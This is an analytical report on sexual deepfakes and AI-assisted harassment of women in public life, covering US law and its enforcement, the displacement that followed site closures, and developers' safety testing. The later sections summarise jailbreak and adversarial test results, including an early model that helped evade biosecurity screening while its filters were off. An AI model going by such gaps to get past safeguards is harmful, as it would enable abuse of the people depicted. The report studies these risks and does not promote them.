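Nina Jankowicz, who runs the American Sunlight Project and has been a target herself, calls the deepfakes "a direct assault on women in leadership". The search provides little evidence that this was the motive. The material was on sites that people visit for pornography, and the researchers found no link between a member's party and her chance of being a target. Someone who wanted to silence political opponents would probably target one party more than the other, although 26 cases are too few to rule out such a pattern. Demand for pornography could explain most of these deepfakes, though they can still damage a woman's career if colleagues or voters find them.

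Benjamin Shultz, the group's lead researcher, has since run a similar search of two dozen deepfake sites for the names of about 2,200 members of parliament in eight democracies. *Who Gets Deepfaked?* reports preliminary results: dozens of the names appeared, and gender was by far the strongest predictor of which ones did. Age, seniority and migration background predicted little.

Legislators were also less likely to appear on these sites if their country had an explicit law against sexual deepfakes, which Shultz takes as a sign that such laws can deter. This is weak evidence because it comes from only eight countries. The difference could also arise because the countries with laws have politicians who are less well known abroad, or languages that few visitors to these sites speak.

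### Other abuse of politicians

Men in politics also receive a great deal of abuse. *When the public turns hostile* (Bergia and Weinberg, 2026) reports a survey of 519 members of parliament for the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the global organisation of national parliaments. The survey approached every member in Argentina, Benin, Italy, Malaysia and the Netherlands, along with 3,390 randomly selected members worldwide. In Argentina 159 members answered (48%), and in Benin 48 did (44%). The totals imply that fewer than one in ten of the worldwide selection replied.

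The table compares their results with the search for members of Congress.

| Measure | Women | Men | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named on deepfake sites, US Congress | 17% | 0.3% | 65 |
| Online violence in the past year, Argentina | 82% | 70% | 1.2 |
| Online violence in the past year, Benin | 64% | 74% | 0.9 |
| Any violence by the public, five countries | 76% | 68% | 1.1 |

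"Violence" here includes insults, threats and false stories. The gap is statistically significant in Argentina but not in Benin, because only 14 women there answered.

Male and female politicians therefore face anger at similar rates, but sexual deepfakes almost always depict women. A general wish to intimidate politicians cannot explain this difference, so either the makers want sexual pictures of women, or people who want to hurt a politician choose sexual humiliation when she is a woman. A 2018 British study of 180 members of parliament, which Bergia and Weinberg cite, somewhat supports the second explanation. Women in the study reported less online abuse overall than men but significantly more sexual and racial abuse.

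Only two of the 207 members who answered in Argentina and Benin, one in each country, said that someone had circulated sexually explicit images of them in the past year. The true number may be higher, because members may not know about images of them on pornography sites.

UN News (2026) reports that the survey found AI-generated content and deepfakes increasingly amplify the abuse. The results for Argentina and Benin cannot confirm this because their categories, such as insults and fake news, do not separate AI-made material from other material.

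### The UN Women survey

There is no official list of journalists and campaigners, as there is of members of parliament, so a representative sample is much harder to draw. *Tipping point* (Posetti, Hellmueller and colleagues, 2025) reports on a survey for UN Women, the United Nations body for gender equality. The survey ran from August to November 2025 in five languages, and 641 women from 119 countries answered all the key questions. Most were journalists, human rights defenders or activists.

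Of the 558 women who answered a question about AI, 23.8% said that, to the best of their knowledge, they had experienced online abuse involving AI. The share was 30% among writers and other public communicators, 28% among human rights defenders and activists, and 19% among journalists. If none of the women who skipped the question had experienced such abuse, the overall share would be about 21%.

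A target often cannot tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote an abusive message, so the survey's figures could be too high or too low. Deepfakes account for a minority of the reported cases. *Tipping point* (Posetti, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a second report on the same survey, reports that 6% of the women, or about 40, had been targets of deepfakes or other manipulated pictures, compared with about 130 who reported AI-assisted abuse of any kind.

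The 6% does not show that women in public life face more of this abuse than other women. In the ten-country survey of the general public in 2023, 6.6% of women said someone had digitally altered an image to show them nude or in a sexual way. The surveys covered different countries and asked different questions, but the UN Women question was broader because it was not limited to sexual images.

The recruitment method also limits the survey's findings. The researchers distributed the survey through UN agencies, journalists' organisations and groups working on gender equality or press safety, and relied on respondents to pass it on. Women who have suffered abuse are probably more likely to belong to these networks and to respond. Posetti and colleagues acknowledge that the results are not generalisable, so the 23.8% cannot be applied to women journalists and activists in general.

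The survey also cannot show that women receive more AI-assisted abuse than men in the same jobs. A further 210 respondents were men, but the two reports give results only for women. A comparison with these men would be weak anyway, because men who belong to such networks may be unusual too.

### The case of James Florence

Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, used detection software on 187,778 posts from X, Bluesky and Reddit and classed 5.9% of election-related images as deepfakes. Most were harmless or had nothing to do with politics, and harmful ones drew only 0.1% of all views on X. The low viewership is reassuring about their influence on voters, but less so for the people pictured, who can be harassed without a large audience.

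James Florence, a computer professional from Plymouth, Massachusetts, spent 16 years harassing women he knew. His victims were private people, but the court papers show in unusual detail how such harassment works. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Agreed Upon Statement of Facts* (2025), whose allegations Florence admitted, describes what he did to seven of them.

Between about September 2023 and July 2024, a man used two platforms to create at least three chatbots that impersonated a woman identified as Victim 1. He programmed them with her personal and professional details. If a stranger asked where she lived, a chatbot could give her real home address and add, "Why don't you come over?"

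Florence had impersonated women for more than a decade before that, through fake profiles on sites such as Facebook. With the chatbots, he no longer had to write the replies himself, and they could talk to many strangers at once. Most of his other methods did not need AI. He broke into accounts, stole underwear and posted photographs of it, and by 2011 was putting women's faces on other women's nude bodies. The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts' *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced to Nine Years* (2025) counts 62 accounts and thousands of fake explicit images, but does not separate the AI-made images from the rest.

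Florence clearly wanted to humiliate Victim 1. He linked his posts to her real Twitter account and urged viewers to share her pictures everywhere. He also had a private sexual interest in her and kept a phone case printed with her picture among the stolen underwear. Money seems to have mattered little to him, though agents found evidence that he had sold or tried to sell pictures of another victim.

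Florence's posts also let other people blackmail Victim 1, and he did not need to know or pay them. Strangers threatened to send the pictures to her coworkers or students unless she met their demands, which included making sexual images for them.

In April 2025 he pleaded guilty to seven counts of cyberstalking and one of possessing child pornography. On 23 July a federal judge sentenced him to nine years in prison, followed by ten years of supervised release. The sentence covers all eight counts, so it does not show what he would have received for the chatbots alone. When he was sentenced, ten months after his arrest, many of his victims were still receiving messages from strangers.

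### Whether targets withdraw from public life

Shultz writes that sexual deepfakes have driven many targets out of public life or their careers, but gives no count. Surveys provide some numbers, though most are about abuse in general, and many are about what people considered doing rather than what they did.

Bergia and Weinberg asked Argentine members of parliament whether violence had made them consider steps such as refusing interviews, avoiding debates, changing a vote or resigning. Of those who answered the survey, 38.3% had considered at least one. Bergia and Weinberg later describe the same 38.3% as having changed their behaviour, but the question was only about whether they had considered it. Three members who said violence had harmed their well-being had considered resigning. The survey covered only sitting members, so it could not count any who had already left.

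Other surveys asked what people did in response to abuse. In the UN Women survey, 41% of women said they censored themselves on social media because of online abuse, and 19% said they did so at work. Bergia and Weinberg also cite research that found the share of New Zealand MPs who went out less because of harassment rose from 12% to 40%. These figures are still self-reported, and they don't separate AI-made abuse from other abuse.

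In surveys of women journalists, the share who said they censored themselves on social media rose from 30% of 714 respondents in 2020 to 45% of 351 in 2025. Posetti and colleagues report that this increase is statistically significant, but the test assumes random samples, and both groups were volunteers. The researchers also invited 2020 participants who had agreed to take part in further research, and those most affected by abuse may have been most eager to return. The rise may be real, but it could also reflect differences in who responded.

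Direct observations are scarce. Victim 1 deleted her Twitter account after Florence linked it to photographs of her stolen underwear, harassment that did not require AI. One journalist told the UN Women researchers that she had resigned in December 2023 because she could not cope with the pressure, but her account does not mention AI.

Researchers could get better evidence by comparing the later behaviour of targets with that of similar people who were not targeted. Legislators' speeches, votes and decisions to stand again are public records, so this comparison is possible for the women legislators whose names appeared on deepfake sites. Researchers would need to know when each woman learned of the pictures, because the pictures could not have silenced her before then.

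Some targets fight back. Bergia and Weinberg cite research in which threats made some politicians more determined to continue. In the UN Women survey, 22% of women journalists had reported online abuse to the police, twice the share in 2020, although those two samples have the same weakness. Among all the women who went to the police, only 10% said charges followed, and 24% said officers had made them feel responsible for protecting themselves, for example by leaving social media or avoiding controversial subjects.

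## Spring 2025: a new US law and the closing of MrDeepFakes

Displacement is the movement of an activity to another site or tool after a closure or a new restriction. When a site for sexual deepfakes closes, its users can give up or go elsewhere. If demand drives the abuse, displacement should be common, because the people who want the pictures remain after the supplier is gone.

On 28 April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish sexual deepfakes. The celebrity deepfake site MrDeepFakes shut down around 5 May. Its operators said a "critical service provider" had permanently cut off service. The provider may have acted because of the bill, but Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro note that this is unconfirmed.

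### What the Act punishes and requires

The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, covers both real intimate images and "digital forgeries", its term for sexual deepfakes. The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish a forgery of an identifiable adult online without consent, if the publisher means to cause harm or the publication does cause it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. For a forgery of a child, the maximum is three years, and prosecutors must show that the publisher wanted to humiliate or harass the child or to arouse someone. The Act also applies to sextortion, since threatening to publish a forgery carries up to 18 months if the target is an adult and 30 months if the target is a child.

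The Act does not criminalise requesting, making, buying or viewing a sexual deepfake. It therefore targets supply, unlike the South Korean law that punishes people for owning or viewing one. The Act also covers a forgery only if it would look real to a reasonable person. Courts may have to decide whether that includes the many sexual deepfakes that carry a watermark or a label identifying them as fake.

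The Act also requires sites that host users' content, or regularly publish intimate images without consent, to give people a way to request removal. Once someone makes a request, the site has 48 hours to take the image down and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), the criminal part applied immediately, but platforms had a year, until 19 May 2026, to comply with the removal rules.

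This duty helps only a target who knows about the picture and can say where it is. On 4chan, threads usually disappear within days, possibly before anyone can act on a request. Critics worry that people will use the 48-hour deadline to censor lawful material. There are some grounds for this worry, because the Act protects a platform from liability for removing an image in good faith even if the image turns out to be legal.

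### Predicting what would have happened otherwise

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro looked for displacement on three other sites between November 2024 and September 2025. They do not name two of them. Website A is a forum with a section for fakes of well-known people, and Website B is an image board where users tag their own posts. The third is 4chan, where they counted all posts on the Adult Requests board.

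Comparing activity before and after the vote would be misleading if a whole site was growing anyway. The researchers therefore used a synthetic control, which is a weighted average of the site's other pornographic sections. If Xⱼₜ is the number of posts in section j in week t, the predicted number of deepfake posts is

predicted postsₜ = Σⱼ wⱼ Xⱼₜ

The weights wⱼ cannot be negative and must add up to 1. A program chooses the weights that best reproduce the deepfake section's activity before the vote, and the researchers use the same weights for the weeks after it.

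Suppose, with invented numbers, that the deepfake section had 1,000 posts a week before the vote, while two other sections had 600 and 1,400. Weighting those two sections by one half each gives 1,000, which matches the deepfake section. If they later rise to 700 and 1,500, the same weights predict 1,100 posts for the deepfake section. If it actually has 1,800, the gap is +700.

To judge whether a gap is unusual, the researchers repeated the procedure for each of the other sections, as if the vote had affected that one. For every section, they divided the average squared error after the vote by the average before it. The ratio is high if a section followed its prediction closely before the vote but not after. If the deepfake section has the highest of the 27 ratios, the p-value is 1/27, or 0.037, which is roughly how often it would rank first by chance if it were no different from the others.

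| Weekly count | Average gap after the vote | Rank of the ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfake posts | +737 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, newly active contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" posts | +103 | 1st of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, newly active contributors of "AI-generated" posts | +11 | 1st of 56 | 0.018 |
| 4chan, Adult Requests posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 | 0.100 |
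| Website B, "Fakes" posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" posts | −65 | 8th of 48 | 0.167 |

The extra posts in the 23 weeks after the vote add up to about 23% of all posts in Website A's deepfake section during the study. The share is about 15% for the 4chan board and 5% for the "AI-generated" tag on Website B.

The 4chan figure includes replies, thanks and finished pictures as well as requests. In early 2026, about a fifth of the board's posts were requests. At that rate, 3,294 extra posts a week would include about 700 extra requests.

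The Website B data are weaker evidence of displacement than they appear in the table. The "Fakes" tag, which is for pictures altered to look like someone else, is the closest of the three to sexual deepfakes, and it showed no significant change. The "AI-generated" tag can also cover pictures of invented people, so its growth may have little to do with real people. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro acknowledge that users may also have started tagging the same kind of picture differently.

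### Did the vote and the closure cause the rise?

On Website A, activity in the deepfake section began to rise above its predicted level in mid-March, about six weeks before the House vote. The closure of MrDeepFakes in May cannot explain a rise that began in March. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users may have anticipated the Act, which the Senate had passed in February. But the UK's Online Safety Act also required sites to assess their risk of hosting illegal content by 16 March.

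The researchers reran the analysis with 16 March as the starting date. The average gap in posts hardly changed, at +763, but the ratio of errors rose from 79 to 635. Part of that increase is expected, because the new date moves the weeks of early divergence out of the "before" period. The check confirms that activity rose and stayed high, but it cannot separate the effects of the British deadline, anticipation of the American law, and any other cause in March.

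An outage complicates the comparison on 4chan, because the whole site was offline from 14 to 25 April and came back three days before the vote. The other boards went down too, so the prediction accounts for the outage itself, but not for boards recovering at different speeds. People who had waited 11 days to post a request may have returned sooner than people who only wanted to look at pictures. That could explain a burst of posts in May, but it is unlikely to explain a gap that averages more than 3,000 posts a week until September.

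The 4chan comparison also had only nine other boards, so its lowest possible p-value was 0.10 and no result could have met the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro mark this result as significant because it reached the 0.10 minimum.

The deepfake series are unlikely to have come first on all three sites by luck. Their rank shows that they changed more than other series on the same site, but it doesn't show why. Better tools could produce the same pattern. For example, a new model that animates photographs would increase posts in a deepfake section but have little effect on a section about vintage pornography, and the increase would look like an effect of the law.

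The size of the rise also suggests that uploaders moving from MrDeepFakes were not the only cause. MrDeepFakes had gained about 43,000 videos in nearly six years, or roughly 140 a week, while Website A alone received 737 more posts a week than predicted. Posts and videos are different units, and uploads to MrDeepFakes may have grown by 2025. But Website A also had about 2,500 more newly active contributors than predicted, while MrDeepFakes had only 1,880 uploaders up to November 2023. Some contributors are counted twice, because anyone who returns after two months without posting is classed as "newly active" again. Even so, former uploaders are unlikely to account for all of them. Some of the rest may have been MrDeepFakes viewers who started posting, and others may have had no connection with the site.

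The study is therefore good evidence that deepfake activity on these sites did not fall, but weaker evidence that the vote and the closure made it rise. It cannot show whether the total across all sites went up or down, because it has no weekly figures for MrDeepFakes and does not track users from one site to another. It also counts posts, not views. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro consider their figures a likely lower bound on the growth in engagement, but MrDeepFakes had a very large audience that never posted, and some of those people may have stopped watching.

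The data end in September 2025, about four months after the criminal ban took effect and nearly eight months before platforms had to remove anything. They can be used to study the effects of the law's announcement and the closing of a large site, but not the effect of the removal requirement.

Later evidence suggests that demand stayed high. In early 2026, Cui and colleagues collected about 13,700 posts a week from the Adult Requests board. That was a third more than the board's average during the earlier study, although a busy thread had moved there since then. Traffic to the leading nudify sites held steady between the vote and October 2025.

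### Civitai's restrictions and the models that survived them

In May 2025, Civitai extended its ban on content depicting real people from bounties to models and images across the whole site. It had prohibited such bounties in August 2024, but requesters continued to post them, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*.

Payment companies influenced Civitai's rules more than they influenced what its users wanted. The site paused card payments on 23 May 2025 after losing its mainstream processor, and turned to cryptocurrency. Losing card payments could threaten a company that had to pay for staff and servers, but it mattered much less to people who wanted models of celebrities, since most of those models were free and bounties were small.

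The ban also came after millions of downloads. Cui and colleagues found links on the 4chan board to 1,451 explicit models, and 98.7% of these links led to a single public archive that keeps models other hosts have removed. Nearly all the archived models had first appeared on Civitai or Hugging Face. The original host had deleted 63% of them, about 900 models, at least once, but all of these were still available to download.

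This does not mean that 63% of deleted models survive, since people link to an archive largely because the original has gone, and a model that disappeared completely would not be in the sample. Deletion may still reduce use, because people browsing Civitai no longer come across the model, and archive users have to know where to look. Nobody has published download counts for the archive that would show how large this effect is. Cui and colleagues conclude that hosts should concentrate on stopping such models before publication. That would prevent more copies than deleting them later, but it would not affect video tools that need only one photograph.

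### Enforcement since May 2026

The FTC (2026) enforces the removal duty. It wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, the week before it opened a website for complaints on 19 May 2026. The next day it warned 12 nudify services that seemed to offer no way to request removal. Violations can cost up to $53,088 each. In September the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) invited complaints from anyone still waiting after 48 hours.

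The Act is poorly suited to nudify services, though they have been warned under it. It does not prohibit making fake nudes, so a service could add a removal form and continue making them. If the service sends each picture only to the customer who ordered it, the target will rarely know there is anything to remove.

Prosecutors have used the criminal part of the Act against both a large site and individuals. In June 2026 US authorities seized the domains of CFake and SOCFake. TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) describes this as the first domain seizure under the Act. French police arrested a man in Nice whom they accuse of helping to run CFake. Investigators found about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 people, more than three times as many people as MrDeepFakes had named in 2023. The site had 4 million views a month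 and was still running a year after the Act became law, so the threat of prosecution alone had not closed it.

The seizure could provide another test of displacement, but researchers would again find it hard to separate its effects from those of the removal duty, which had begun less than a month earlier.

*First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports that James Strahler of Ohio, the first person convicted under the Act, received 15 years in prison in September 2026. He had sent women threats and AI-made sexual images of them, and had posted sexual images of boys from his community. The Act allows at most three years for an offence, so most of the sentence probably reflects his other crimes, which included cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child abuse. He kept harassing women after local police had charged and released him. In a separate case,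 the Justice Department has charged two people over an alleged scheme to make and distribute sexual deepfakes.

### Bans on nudify tools and suits against operators

Other measures target the tools instead of publication. The EU's ban on nudification tools is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect. The British government announced in December 2025 that it would criminalize creating or supplying such tools. These bans could apply to services that never publish a picture, which are hard to reach under the US Act.

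The tools are difficult to define, however, because a general image editor may also be able to undress people. Minnesota has passed its own ban, and xAI has sued to block it as unconstitutional. A commentary on Techdirt, a technology and law site, condemns both nudify apps and the use of Grok to undress people, but calls the Minnesota law far too broad. A narrower law might survive in court but miss products like Grok, which caused the largest known surge.

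San Francisco has sued the operators of 16 undressing websites. State attorneys general have also written to payment companies and search engines, according to Ding and colleagues, who compare the whole effort to a game of whack-a-mole because each site or model that disappears is soon replaced. The comparison fits the nudify market, but a measure may still have some effect, because a new site may have fewer users than the one it replaces.

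### Has any measure reduced total abuse?

The clearest reductions are on single platforms. MrDeepFakes never had as much discussion as the Reddit board it replaced, though some members went to other forums and private chats. Sexual deepfakes also probably became less common on X after the platform introduced restrictions in January 2026. In both cases, some of the abuse may have continued elsewhere.

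Research on other kinds of bans is similarly mixed. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite studies in which a ban reduced activity and abuse on the platform that imposed it, and others in which users continued the same behavior elsewhere. The closest parallel to 2025 is a pair of US laws from 2018 against online sex trafficking. Two large sites for sex advertisements closed within weeks of the vote in Congress. The closures had no apparent effect on prostitution arrests or violence against women, and within months advertisements and visits had increased on sites outside US jurisdiction.

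Those researchers could use police records to look for effects beyond the sites that closed. No comparable records exist for sexual deepfakes, because most targets never contact the police and many do not know about the pictures. Repeating the 2023 ten-country survey would be a start, particularly if it compared countries that have since passed different laws. But it would also miss victims who do not know about the pictures, and nudify apps have become so much easier to use since 2023 that the number of victims could have risen even if a law prevented a good deal of abuse.

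## What AI developers test for and monitor

When a large AI company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card describing the company's tests and the protections it added. Many companies also have a safety framework that states in advance which dangers they will measure and how they will respond. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025.

For biological weapons and cyberattacks, these frameworks set thresholds that affect how a company releases a model. They set no score that would hold back a release over sexual deepfakes, fraud or harassment, for which companies mostly test whether the model refuses requests that break its rules.

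### Thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers three tracked categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The company rates dangerous capabilities as High or Critical. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as rating GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity and High for the other two categories.

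Developers may still release a model that crosses a risk threshold. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it after strengthening security, increasing monitoring and training the model to resist misuse.

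Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, and places the model between the two thresholds, with some uncertainty. Anyone can use Fable, while only vetted people and organisations get direct access to Mythos.

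Outside specialists also test for biological misuse, and their findings can change a model before its public release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes one such case. SecureBio received access on 26 October and found that an early version, with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, and before the public release on 17 November, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request on that test. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so the fix strengthened a second layer of protection.

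Google and xAI had frameworks of similar scope in 2025. Google's September version covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and loss of control. xAI's August version covered loss of control and malicious use, mainly weapons and cyberattacks. Neither included a threshold for sexual deepfakes, which Grok was producing in large numbers on X by the end of that year.

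Anthropic's threshold for harmful manipulation is the closest thing to a threshold for fraud, since a model that can run an influence campaign may also be good at persuading people to send money. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range for the second tier of this threshold. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy and the people being persuaded were simulated.

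### Tests of whether a model refuses

Companies test for everyday misuse by sending a model requests that break their rules and grading the replies. By August 2025, OpenAI had reported that its recent models handled its standard set of such requests almost perfectly, which made the set useless for measuring progress. OpenAI now also uses harder conversations modelled on real ones that earlier models handled badly.

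OpenAI's July 2025 card for ChatGPT agent reports that, on the harder set, the model responded safely in 80% of cases involving threatening harassment, 83% of those involving non-violent wrongdoing and 85% of those involving sexual content about minors. An earlier model, o3, scored 67%, 74% and 78%.

OpenAI deliberately chose difficult cases for these tests and, according to the GPT-6 Astra card, runs them without the additional filters that protect the public product. A 20% failure rate on harassment therefore does not mean that one in five such requests succeeds in ordinary use. The scores are better for comparing models than for estimating how much abuse takes place.

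The categories are also too broad to show how a model handles particular abuses. "Non-violent wrongdoing" presumably includes fraud and many other offences, so a model could improve on the category overall while getting worse at refusing fraud requests.

Fraud is difficult to test in this way because many requests look innocent. A model should refuse to write a fake message from a bank, but a romance scammer may ask only for a warm reply to a lonely widow. Tests of agents (models that carry out tasks with other software) better reflect the problem because they grade the model's actions as well as its final answer. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra behaved more safely than its predecessor when users asked an agent to commit fraud.

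Weak results on refusal tests do not always delay a release. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic released the model after finding that safety instructions in its own chat product improved the results. In June 2026, Anthropic had also reported that the previous generation had room for improvement in some areas of child safety. OpenAI refers to a "safety bar" for its models' behaviour, so companies may have unpublished internal limits for these harms.

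Many of the newer tests protect the person using the model. OpenAI has six sets of tests for users under 18, including sets on self-harm, eating disorders and emotional reliance, and Anthropic tests how Claude responds to users with suicidal thoughts. These tests do not cover a girl whose classmate uploads her photograph, because she is not the user.

Companies also test their models against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks for GPT-6 Astra covers biological, violent and cybersecurity requests. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor. A model that resists these prompts may also resist attempts to get help with fraud or harassment, but the scores do not measure that.

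### Images, video and voices

Claude produces only text, so Anthropic has no reason to test whether it can make a nude picture. But Claude could still write a blackmailer's messages or the code for a nudify site.

In its April 2026 system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI warned that, without safeguards, the model's greater realism could allow more convincing sexual and political deepfakes of real people. It repeated the warning in almost the same words for Images 2.5 in September. The safeguards check both the written request and the generated image before the user sees it.

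In its September 2025 system card for the video model Sora 2, OpenAI reported that the safeguards stopped 98.4% of attempts to make sexual content using a real person's likeness. The attempts came from adversarial testing, so the 1.6% that got through doesn't measure how often the safeguards fail in ordinary use. OpenAI also restricted uploads of photographs showing people when it launched the model, which probably prevented more abuse than a filter alone would have.

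To estimate the number of sexual deepfakes a service makes, one needs three figures:

abusive images = N × a × f

where N is the number of image requests, a is the share that ask for a sexual deepfake, and f is the share of those that get past the safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people make 4 billion images a week with its products. If one request in 10,000 asked for a sexual deepfake and 2% of those succeeded, the result would be 8,000 a week, about twice the output of the 4chan board that Cui and colleagues studied. Both percentages are invented. Testing before release gives a rough idea of f, but a company can learn a only by watching how people use the product.

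There is some evidence that f is above zero. Ding and colleagues cite a Wired investigation that found people had used ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to turn photographs of clothed women into pictures of them in bikinis.

In 2024, OpenAI published a test for voice impersonation by GPT-4o, a model that could speak. The model was supposed to use only a few approved voices, and a second program stopped it if it switched to another. This program caught every meaningful deviation in OpenAI's tests. Because the product had fixed voices, the result is of little use for judging services that copy whatever voice a customer chooses.

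The table summarises what these companies have published. "None published" does not mean that a company has no internal test or limit.

| Harm | Published tests | Threshold affecting release | Published reporting after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Tests by staff and outside specialists | Yes, at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI | Risk reports |
| Cyberattack | Tests of finding and exploiting flaws | Yes, at OpenAI and Google | Incident and misuse reports |
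| Fraud | Refusal tests, including for agents | None published | Selected cases |
| Harassment | Refusal tests | None published | Selected cases |
| Sexual deepfakes | A score for OpenAI's Sora 2 | None published | Totals for child abuse material |
| Voice impersonation | A test of GPT-4o's fixed voices | None published | No regular count |

### What the law counts as catastrophic

The thresholds partly reflect legal requirements. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Anthropic lists SB 53 among the laws its compliance framework is meant to satisfy.

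SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage or lost property, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading its developer's or user's control, or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or doing something that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

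Sexual deepfakes fall outside this definition, however many people they harm, because each case is a separate incident and making such images is not among the listed kinds of conduct. Most fraud falls outside it too. A single incident must cause more than $1 billion in losses to qualify, and all the AI-related losses reported to the FBI in 2025 totaled $893 million. A fully automated fraud of that size could qualify in principle, since the list includes theft.

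The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, which Anthropic's framework also covers, requires developers to assess four specific risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Developers must also consider whether their models pose other large-scale risks, so the code could cover sexual deepfakes more readily than SB 53 could.

These laws give a company with limited time before a release a legal reason to finish the required tests first. Companies may still test for other harms, and other laws cover some of them. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, for example, covers publishing sexual deepfakes.

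The focus on extreme risks also comes from international politics. At the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, governments emphasised dangers from the most advanced models. The 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues is narrower than the previous year's and leaves subjects such as bias and privacy to others, but it still covers scams and sexual deepfakes.

### Incident records and the news

The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs one of the main databases of AI incidents, and Bengio and colleagues use it to track harm from AI-made content. Software finds news articles about AI, summarises them and labels each event as an incident if harm has happened or a hazard if harm could happen.

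The entries cover events of very different scale. OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026) covers a product launch, which the software included because the model could be used for hacking. The OECD's entry on Australian schools covers more than 100 reported cases of abuse. Counting entries would give both equal weight.

In *Generative AI Misuse* (2024), Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind classified about 200 cases of misuse that the media reported between January 2023 and March 2024. The most common goal was to influence public opinion (27%), while scams and fraud accounted for 18%. Most cases involved easily available tools and little technical skill, and faking a person's likeness was among the most common methods.

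These percentages describe what journalists reported in that period, when elections and fake videos of politicians were getting a lot of attention. The press will cover a fake call from a president even if nobody believes it, but it covers few of the cases in which schoolgirls are targeted with fake nudes. Abuse also becomes less newsworthy as it becomes more common, so a database can record fewer incidents while the number of victims rises.

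Police and charity records avoid some of these problems but have others. Amazon's checks of its training data produced most of NCMEC's AI-related reports in 2025, so a change in how one company searches can alter the total far more than a change in offenders' behavior.

### What companies report about misuse

AI companies have records of what people asked their models to do, which journalists and the police lack. In an October 2025 overview of its safety work, OpenAI lists threat reports, public enforcement reports and cooperation with the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC).

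The threat reports consist mostly of case studies. Anthropic's August 2025 report describes a criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. It also describes a Telegram bot for romance scammers that had more than 10,000 users a month and used Claude to write emotionally intelligent messages. The report does not state how many people the romance scammers defrauded.

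OpenAI's October 2025 report describes scam operations in countries such as Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. The company estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to commit them. That is encouraging, but one scammer can reuse a good script on thousands of people, while people who check suspicious messages mainly protect themselves.

OpenAI publishes the number of child sexual abuse reports it sends to NCMEC. It sent about 75,000 in the first half of 2025, compared with fewer than 1,000 in the first half of 2024. Some of these reports concern abuse images that users uploaded, so the total is not a count of AI-made images. More users, new image features and better detection could all have contributed to the rise.

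These reports focus on offenders partly because companies often see little about the victims. A company can see that someone asked for a hundred friendly messages, but not who received them or whether anyone paid. It can see more with image editing, because the user uploads the target's photograph. Fontana and colleagues estimated the apparent sex and public role of people targeted using Grok from public posts alone. Without identifying anyone, an image company could publish similar figures for the requests it blocks. Those figures would be far better evidence of demand than a news database.

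### A review of social-impact testing

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, compared what developers test with what outsiders test. They examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing models and 183 evaluations done after release, and interviewed some developers. They looked at effects including bias, harmful content, privacy, environmental impact and working conditions.

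Developers' own reporting was sparse and often superficial, and in some areas, including bias and environmental impact, it had declined. Academics and nonprofits covered bias and harmful content more broadly and rigorously. But outsiders usually cannot see a company's training data or usage records, so they cannot fill every gap.

The review measures what developers disclosed, so reporting could decline even if developers tested as much as before. Its categories are also broader than the abuses described here. A company could score well on harmful content by testing for hate speech, without ever checking whether its model can be used to make fake nude images of real people.

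### Legal limits on testing

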